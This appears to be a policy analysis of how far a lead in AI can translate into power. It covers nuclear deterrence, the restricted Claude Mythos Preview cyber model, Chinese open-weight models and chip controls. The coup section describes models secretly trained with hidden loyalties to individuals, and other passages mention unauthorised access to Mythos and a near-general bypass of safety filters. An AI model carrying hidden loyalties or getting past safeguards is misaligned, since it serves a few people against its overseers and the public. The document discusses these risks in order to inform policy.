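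Policymakers already compare AI to nuclear weapons, and Hatz (2025), in a systematic review of how the analogy is used, calls for continued critical engagement with such precedents. One important difference is that a lead in AI might speed up the leader's research, whereas a bomb could not help design the next one and the American lead grew through ordinary factory work.

### How rare such jumps are

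Nuclear weapons are an extreme case. AI Impacts looked for others in 37 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) reports ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier course, and five more that put one 10 to 100 years ahead. On average, a trend had one jump of more than a century every thousand years. That rate is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked many of the trends on the suspicion that they contained a jump.

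Few of the ten gave anyone lasting power over others. The ten include an Egyptian pyramid, a bridge in New York and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, which lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. But it carried a small payload and could hit nothing smaller than a city, and Germany still lost the war that year.

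The Soviet Union made the first successful test flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957. Such missiles cut the time needed to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. American experts feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead and pushed for a crash programme. Being first gave the Soviet Union a prototype, but it also alarmed the United States, which then built more missiles. In 1961 the Soviet Union had only four and the United States had about forty, according to an intelligence estimate cited by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2022).

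Of the ten technologies on Grace's list, only nuclear weapons have a strong claim to have changed the balance between great powers by themselves, and the first country to have them soon lost its monopoly. This is an interpretation, since the survey measured technologies, not power. It also has little bearing on Kokotajlo's argument, which requires fast progress but not a sudden jump. Britain's industrial lead, for example, came from decades of steady improvement.

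Grace's cases also show how steady improvement can have an abrupt effect. Aeroplanes got faster and flew farther year by year, but they could not break the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until their range reached about 1,600 miles. In 1919 they reached that range and were immediately about four times as fast as the best liners. An AI that improves smoothly could change a military balance just as suddenly if some task, such as finding a hidden submarine, stays impossible until the AI or the sensors it designs are good enough.

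### Submarines and nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is the main reason to doubt that a country could use a lead in AI to dominate others, because a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons can do unacceptable damage to any country that tries to defeat it. The safest weapons for retaliation are on submarines, which are hard to find. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on their submarines staying hidden.

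In a February 2026 paper, *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have advanced as much as it otherwise would in a century. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class ballistic missile submarines. Before the last one was first deployed, sensing technology would already be 50 years past the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

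The example has some basis in current research. Superconductors can detect the slight magnetic disturbance that a metal hull causes, but they need extreme cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, but they had no confirmed breakthrough when the paper appeared. One of the ten jumps in Grace's survey came from a superconducting ceramic found in 1987, which raised the record temperature from about 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero.

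Aschenbrenner expects that a country with a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. Better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that got through. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an analyst's blog post that is more specific about the obstacles, concludes that a first strike becomes technically feasible if AI makes large space systems far cheaper and speeds up military research, and that only the United States and China could attempt one.

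Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive. A leader who ordered an all-out strike would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons, trusting every part of the plan to work even though it relied on capabilities nobody could test in advance. A few surviving missiles could kill millions. This is a strong objection to an all-out strike, but a country might still gain a good deal if an adversary merely suspected that its own submarines were no longer hidden.

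That suspicion could itself be dangerous. Pruet and colleagues consider a country that is permanently behind in AI and must decide whether to attack its rival's AI programme or wait. In simplified form, an attack makes sense if

s × p × D > A

where p is the chance that the rival will otherwise gain a decisive advantage, D is the damage that would do, s is the chance that the attack prevents it, and A is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If AI improves gently with more resources, D is modest and waiting is better. If a small lead can suddenly become decisive, D may be large enough to justify an attack. With s and p both at 50%, the damage would have to be more than four times the cost of attacking. Alexander imagines China in this position, three months behind in the race to superintelligence and considering strikes on American data centres. Neither side attacked to preserve or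 break the nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, which suggests that governments set A very high.

Pruet and colleagues don't claim to know which of these worlds is coming, and none of the security experts they interviewed was confident they could predict it. The tenfold acceleration in the submarine example is an assumption. The paper reports very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science and no sound way to project them. It quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI might slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, and Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. It leaves open whether a country with ten times as much computing power as its adversary would make discoveries decisively faster. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told the OpenAI team that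 the effect on armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb the technology. A navy that took 20 years to install new sensors would get little from a century of scientific progress made in ten years.

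## Claude Mythos Preview and the power of exclusive access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than any public model at exploiting software flaws, and let only about 50 organisations use it. This was a small test of whether a jump in capability gives its holder sudden power. The model gave its users a real advantage in computer security, and rivals probably needed some months to match it. But Anthropic soon lost sole control of that advantage, because the American government began deciding who could use the model's successor.

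### Who could use it

Eleven outside companies and foundations joined at the launch on April 7, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), partners were to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to release similar models once it could block their most dangerous output.

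On the first day of restricted access, a small group in a private online forum got into the model without permission, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

The American government used the model but opposed wider access to it. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic espionage, was using it by late April. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was now drafting guidance to let agencies get around that designation. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 120 organisations. Officials feared misuse and worried that Anthropic had too few chips to serve so many customers without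 slowing the government's own work.

Anthropic expanded the programme to roughly 200 partners in more than 15 countries in early June, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Access then changed several times within a month.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic gives partners a successor, Mythos 5, and sells the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with added safeguards |
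| June 12 | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| October 6 | Anthropic opens a programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |

The June 12 order took effect at once and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that a narrow bypass should not force a company to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared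 by U.S. for wider use*, report that OpenAI also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, at first offering it only to government-approved partners.

So the government could shut down a leading company's best product with one letter. Foreign partners also depended on the government's decisions. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still working with officials on access for the others. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models that matter for national security, and significant compute for testing them.

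### How far it stood above public models

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was publicly available. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one.

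The jump is less clear on METR's broader software tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview. The interval for that estimate, 8.5 to 55 hours, lies inside the interval for Opus 4.6. Only five of the tasks take people 16 hours or more, as The Decoder notes, so METR could not tell how far apart the two models were.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from developing a way to exploit it, both of which an attacker needs to do. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On one of the benchmarks, which requires a model to carry out a whole simulated operation, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of runs,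 compared with 17% for Opus 4.8, a later public model.

The model's advantage in finding flaws is less certain. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's free credits paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

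The hardest test was probably curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in this work were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. These advantages would still matter, because people have to check each reported flaw.

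### How long the lead lasted

When Anthropic announced the model, it expected other companies to take 6 to 18 months to release one with similar security skills. Just over three weeks later, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took this as a sign that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected.

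The comparison was misleading because AISI had tested a weaker version of Mythos Preview than the one Anthropic's partners were using. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also finished a second simulation that no model had completed before. The two models looked almost equal on AISI's separate, shorter exercises only because those exercises were too easy. Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of those six every time.

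Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, which put it roughly four months of ordinary progress behind the version Anthropic's partners had. The margins of error are wide and overlap. If the best rival models followed the trend, they would match that version around November 2026, or any time from July 2026 to May 2027 given the uncertainty. A company that stayed three months ahead of the trend, as OpenAI was in April, would match it in August.

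Later events are consistent with those dates but don't confirm them. In June the government thought GPT-5.6 was capable enough to restrict, and in October the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. Anthropic's lead in exploiting flaws probably lasted several months, longer than the first tests suggested but near the low end of Anthropic's own range.

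A small group of approved users kept its advantage for longer than Anthropic kept its lead over OpenAI. OpenAI had similar technology, but it also gave its less restricted models only to vetted defenders. The public could later use Fable 5, but filters limited access to its most dangerous skills by passing security requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that AISI made progress towards a general way around those filters in a brief test before the launch.

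### Attack, defence and the time to install a fix

A head start helps defenders only with the flaws they can close before attackers have comparable tools:

time to find the flaw + time to fix it + time to install the fix < head start

AI has shortened the time it takes to find software flaws more than the time it takes to fix them and install the fixes. Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, according to Hackread's *Claude Mythos AI Identified 10,000+ Software Vulnerabilities in One Month*. One flaw that Anthropic described had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But people still have to confirm each flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and get users to install it. An organisation that updates its machines twice a year could use up a four-month head start before it installed anything.

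The best result for defenders concerned a system that nobody was using yet. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures, which show that a message or program is genuine. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers then withdrew it from the standards process.

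The designers were impressed but did not think the model had been far ahead of human experts. Léo Ducas, one of them, recalls three or four earlier attacks that came very close. The cryptographer Daan van Gent had been working towards one with a colleague and believes they were one modest step short. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) adds that a human reached similar results later the same week, though knowing that an attack existed may have helped.

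The weakness in HAWK would have been far more valuable to an attacker if HAWK had been widely used, because someone who kept it secret could have exploited it until others found it too. Anthropic told the designers in June and gave the American government and industry partners an early copy of its findings before publishing them in July. Even those with exclusive access to a model need people to check its work. In another cryptography project, the model produced a result in a week, and Anthropic's researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct.

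Defenders had far less warning of the October 2026 flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had found two critical flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, so Anthropic's model was not the only one useful for such work by then. Word of the flaws leaked before PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on October 21. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

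By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The lack of reported mass attacks is mildly encouraging evidence that defenders can react in time to a widely known emergency. But five days is a short time, and careful intruders might have gone unnoticed. In mid-November, a Fortune headline quoted a security expert's warning of a "vulnpocalypse" after four major American systems broke in six days.

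### How exclusive access could shift power within a country

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a more extreme use of exclusive access in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let a few people seize control of a state, even an established democracy.

Their argument starts from the fact that rulers depend on other people's cooperation. Anyone who takes power illegally needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run ministries and technicians to keep systems working, and these people can refuse. The August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because troops refused to storm the parliament. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could do without their cooperation.

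Who the AI obeys would then matter a great deal. A head of state might insist that automated forces obey one person instead of the law. A developer, or one of its employees, might secretly train a model to serve them, and the hidden loyalty could spread if the model helped to build later ones. A few executives or officials might also have sole use of models far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons research, with enough chips to run huge numbers of copies. An intelligence explosion would increase this danger by widening the gap between the strongest models and the rest.

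The events of 2026 support the point about narrow control. Anthropic chose which organisations got Mythos Preview, and a small number of officials later chose which could regain access to its successor. The work on HAWK is also a minor example of AI replacing people whose help was once necessary, because the researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. But nobody could have run a ministry or an army with Mythos Preview, so the case provides little evidence of how soon AI could replace the people whose refusal now stops coups.

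In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for domestic mass surveillance, somewhat like an official declining an order. The Pentagon then began looking for other suppliers. One company's refusal has value, but it offers little protection if a competitor will do the same work.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, and that governments require military and government AI to follow the law over any individual's wishes. They want independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and security strict enough to stop a company's own senior staff from tampering with a model. They also want several independent institutions to share access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no government or company is far stronger than the institutions meant to check it. Anthropic's arrangements in 2026 only partly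 followed this last proposal. Many companies had access to Mythos Preview, but none of the named launch partners was a legislature, a court or a public watchdog. The government bodies Anthropic lists as having worked with it that spring were all part of the executive branch.

However, wider access conflicts with security. Every additional user of a model that can break into computers is another possible source of misuse, which was one of the White House's reasons for opposing expanding access to 120 organisations. A developer can reduce the risk by letting institutions use a model through a monitored service without giving them its weights, but the intrusion on the first day of Project Glasswing showed that some risk remains.

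Sceptics can also point out that a coup needs physical force, which a language model does not have, and that established democracies have very rarely suffered one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar answer that this record depends on the many people who could refuse to take part. Their answer is convincing for a future in which AI does most military and government work, but much less so for the next few years if armies automate slowly.

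Competition might keep any one company's lead too short to exploit, and OpenAI's progress in the spring supports this. But competition is a weaker safeguard against heads of government, who may be able to direct several companies at once. Within two weeks in June 2026, the American administration restricted the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Training models to obey the law creates a problem in a constitutional crisis, when each side calls the other's orders illegal. A model that refused both sides could paralyse the legitimate government, and one that chose between them would be deciding a question that belongs to courts and voters. Developers could more easily get agreement on narrower rules, such as refusing to hide surveillance from the bodies that oversee it.

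### Why outsiders cannot see the true gap

All these safeguards depend on someone outside the leading company knowing what its best model can do, and public measurements of this are late and incomplete. METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Its page had no figure for GPT-5.5 even after it had added Mythos Preview.

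Although AISI had access before release, its first published results described a weaker version than the one Anthropic's partners were using. AISI notes that its estimates can change considerably with a later version of the same model, even without a new release. An outsider who compares two products by name may therefore be comparing the wrong versions.

Companies also hold models back for different lengths of time, which can make a lead look larger or smaller than it is:

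true lead = public lead + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Suppose one company's best public model is four months ahead of its rival's. If the company uses its models internally for six months before release and the rival waits only two, the true lead is eight months. If those delays are reversed, the companies are level. Outsiders rarely know either delay, and a company can lengthen its own without telling anyone.

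The public learned of Mythos Preview only because Anthropic chose to announce it, after some partners had already been using it for several weeks. A company that wanted to exploit such a model secretly would have kept quiet. Announcements can also exaggerate a model's abilities, since a company benefits commercially if people believe its product is uniquely powerful. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) mentions accusations that Anthropic had done this. Epoch AI's results show that the model's security skills were more than hype, but Epoch published them two months after the launch, when Anthropic had already released a successor.

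The early access that Anthropic promised the government would let some officials see a gap sooner, but legislators and the public would still depend on those officials. Anthropic has also proposed giving independent evaluators a permanent place inside the company, and they could report to a wider audience. To measure the gap between companies, the evaluators would need the same access at each one.

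## Chinese open-weight models and the shrinking of a lead

OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview's security skills within months, and Chinese developers have trailed the American frontier by a similar interval in most capabilities. On public tests in 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were about three to five months behind the best closed ones, although their developers had far fewer chips. The lag did not clearly grow as American research sped up, but much of that speed-up is too recent to have affected it.

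### Why falling costs don't close a gap by themselves

Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper every year. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost about $5 in 2021, according to figures cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025). The paper distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets every developer, including the leader, achieve more on the same budget.

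The table shows how much effective compute three hypothetical developers can each buy if their budgets never change. One unit is the amount that cost $1 million at the start.

| Training budget | At the start | After costs fall 10-fold | After costs fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| $100 million | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| $1 million | 1 | 10 | 100 |

If a dangerous skill appears at 1,000 units, only the largest spender has it at first. After a tenfold fall in costs, the developer with $100 million has it too, but by then the largest spender has reached 10,000 units.

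The delay between them depends on how fast costs fall:

lag in years = ln(ratio of budgets) ÷ ln(yearly gain in performance per dollar)

Suppose that methods become three times as efficient each year and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. A dollar then buys about 4.2 times as much effective computing power each year, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is 19 months behind. If methods became three times as efficient every six months instead, the lag would be 11 months. Faster progress therefore shortens the follower's lag, provided that both developers get the improvements.

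Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption often fails. The largest spenders have widened the gap by raising their budgets faster than everyone else and keeping some of their methods private. Publishing a model's weights closes the gap for everyone at once, and nobody can undo the release.

The value of a lead also varies by field. Programs that read handwritten digits were over 99% accurate by the early 2000s, so a better one gave its owner almost no advantage, and followers could catch up. In algorithmic trading, the firm with a slightly faster program can take most of the profit. Military competition is probably more like trading, so a lead of a few months could matter there even after it stops mattering in office software.

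### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on it, in January 2025. On a composite of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old, scored 95.5. The gap between open-weight and closed models had been much wider in mid-2023, when Meta's open-weight Llama 2 scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7.

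Other tests put V3 further behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to match V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which gives a lag of 9.8 months, the widest in its record. Yet *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, only a month after V3. One likely reason is that DeepSeek copied a new idea quickly, releasing R1 about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reasoning raised scores a great deal on some tests and little on others.

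Several Chinese companies now take turns leading the open-weight field. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 that July, and four more Moonshot and Zhipu models between February and August 2026. To keep its lead, an American company has to stay ahead of whichever Chinese company is doing best.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and published the weights on November 4. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model has the same 2.8-trillion-weight base as July's Kimi K3 and differs mainly in that it was trained with much more reinforcement learning. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the best American models, but did not release the weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). If Alibaba is right, China is less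 far behind than its open-weight models suggest.

#### A hacking skill in downloadable weights

Moonshot tested the new model's hacking ability before publishing it. Fear was growing at the time that autonomous AI would make cyberattacks much worse (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). On one test, the model scored 90.5%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot then removed cyberattack material from the training, and the score fell to 81% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

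So the precaution prevented only about a sixth of the gain, and anyone with the weights and enough chips could try to train the missing skill back in. The score doesn't show that the model matches Mythos Preview, which was tested differently. But seven months after Anthropic limited a strong hacking model to about 50 organisations, a model with substantial hacking skill was available to everyone. The American government had been able to shut down Mythos 5 with a letter, but no government can shut down weights that people have already downloaded.

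### How long the lag is

Most estimates of the lag are based on when a closed model first reached an open model's score on some test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this method for December 3, 2026, and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI averages the lag over time on its capabilities index, which avoids measuring it only when it is unusually small. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's time horizons instead.

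| Estimate | Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Frontier scores, December 2026 | 93 days |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Artificial Analysis index, mid-2026 | 2 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | METR's time horizons | 4.4 months |
| Dborin | Average of 18 benchmarks | just under 5 months |
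| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows come from the same analysis. Developers can train towards a public benchmark, deliberately or because its questions end up in their data, but not towards questions they have never seen. The private tests are therefore the best evidence that open models are further behind than their usual scores suggest. With only eight such tests, I would not give an exact figure for the difference, but a lag twice as long as the one on public benchmarks is plausible.

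The estimated lag in months depends on how fast models are assumed to improve. Mozilla found that the best closed models could finish tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, a gap of 0.8 doublings. It put the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, which makes the lag 4.4 months. METR's data since 2024 give a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would make the lag less than three months.

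Mozilla also estimated that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months. If both of its trends held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But a similar forecast has already failed. Dborin predicted in the title of a post that an open model would be at the frontier on December 3, 2026, and on that day Raschka found the best one 93 days behind. Dborin's own average across benchmarks had been nearly flat.

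The lag shows no strong sign of growing either. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put it at three months, or about 7 points on the index, and the more recent one put it at four months and 8 points. The timing of a few releases could explain a one-month change.

### How followers catch up

#### Distillation

American officials complain about distillation more than any other channel. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Developers everywhere do use it, and it is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing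 models.

People close to the matter disagree about how much training on the outputs of American models has helped Chinese developers catch up. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. All three sources have an interest in the answer they gave. The length of the lag doesn't show who is right, because a company that copied every American release would need a few months to collect outputs, train on them and test the result, and a company that worked independently with slightly worse methods could also be a few months behind.

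Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly supports the broader explanation, because Moonshot credits the model's gains to a large increase in its own compute for reinforcement learning. Distillation could still have contributed, since a developer can also use a stronger model's answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models may provide a better test, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. If distillation is the main channel, Chinese progress should slow once developers have learned what they can from the American models already on sale.

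#### Research, hiring and theft

Published research is the least controversial channel, and it works in both directions. Anyone who downloads a Chinese model can inspect its architecture, so Chinese companies learn from one another as well as from American papers. But developers usually keep their training data secret. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none disclosed the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. If most past gains in efficiency came from better data, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, a follower who reads every paper must still work out much of the improvement independently.

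Researchers who change employers can share some of what the papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. But hiring leaves little public evidence, and none of the lag estimates can separate its effect from those of other factors.

Theft of a model could shorten the lag far more suddenly. The only public numbers concern opportunities for theft. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during the autumn, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Many of these issues may have been trivial, and the count doesn't show that anyone stole a model.

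### The American advantage in chips

The United States is furthest ahead in compute. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed Chinese companies' shortage of compute to both American export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. So even if the controls ended, Chinese companies could not afford to buy as many chips as their American competitors.

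Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares the total compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms under two scenarios. In one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, it enforces strict controls on renting, smuggling and sales. The table converts these comparisons into months using Forethought's estimate that effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

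| Policy | Compute ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if China expands chip production | Ratio in 2030 if it struggles to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented access | 7-fold (9 months) | 3-fold (5 months) | 5-fold (8 months) |
| Strict controls | 12-fold (12 months) | 5-fold (8 months) | 17-fold (13 months) |

By 2030, the success of Chinese chip-making matters about as much as American policy. Converting compute ratios to months is rough, and each ratio would equal more months if growth slowed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts a tenfold advantage at one to two years, while the 13-fold annual growth rate gives 11 months, mostly because it also counts better methods, which improve alongside compute.

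Chinese developers are doing better on public tests than their chips alone would predict. Rhodium projects that, without stricter enforcement, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power will be six- or sevenfold in 2027. That converts to a lag of eight or nine months, about twice the lag on public tests. Copying may explain the difference, and so may the fact that American companies divide their chips among several competing developers and use many of them to serve customers. On private benchmarks, the lag is close to what the chips would predict.

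#### Whether the controls work

Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up there. Part of their evidence is that Chinese customs records show 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it goes next, so only China's figures count a server shipped through Malaysia as trade between the two. This explains the mismatch but doesn't prove smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers. But the shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, and Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers sell for that much.

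In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed a large gap in the rules that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in overseas data centres. It also required licences for five countries with a high risk of diversion and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. The new rule came too late to affect any model in the record above, so the short lag of 2026 reflects leaky controls and is little evidence of how strict ones would work.

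Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner and would waste the chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but the argument has some force over a long enough period. But for any given level of Chinese production, Rhodium's strict scenario leaves the United States with a larger advantage in 2030. Huang would have to show that the controls themselves cause China's production to expand successfully. Even then, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold with or without controls, and with them it would have been much wider in the years before, which matter most to anyone who expects automated AI research by then.

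Anthropic made a similar argument in May 2026, calling compute the most important ingredient for frontier models and urging democracies not to squander their lead in it. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.

### If only the leader speeds up

A stable lag in months is reassuring only if both sides move at a similar pace. Epoch AI's recent estimate of 8 points over four months equals 2 points a month. Suppose the leader's pace then doubles to 4 points a month, as METR estimates Anthropic's pace roughly did. The table shows what happens after a year under three assumptions about the follower.

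| Follower | Lag after a year | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Learns faster, so that its lag halves | 2 months | 8 points |
| Speeds up as much as the leader, four months later | 4 months | 16 points |
| Stays at the old pace | 8 months | 32 points |

In the last row, the lag keeps growing by half a month every month. For comparison, 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.8, released more than a year later.

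Chinese developers will probably speed up too, because AI models four months behind the frontier should help them about as much as American researchers were helped four months earlier. But if compute is a bottleneck, as some growth models assume, a country with a sixth of the chips would get a smaller speed-up from equally good AI models.

Closed developers may also be gaining an advantage in data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies reinforcement learning on user feedback as the first clear technical area in which closed companies could dominate. A company that serves its own model sees which answers its customers accept, while one that publishes weights sees much less because many people run the model on their own machines.

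The middle row is the best starting assumption, shifting somewhat towards the bottom row as AI does more of the research. Charts of released models may not show the wider gap while Anthropic holds back its best models.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants American law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

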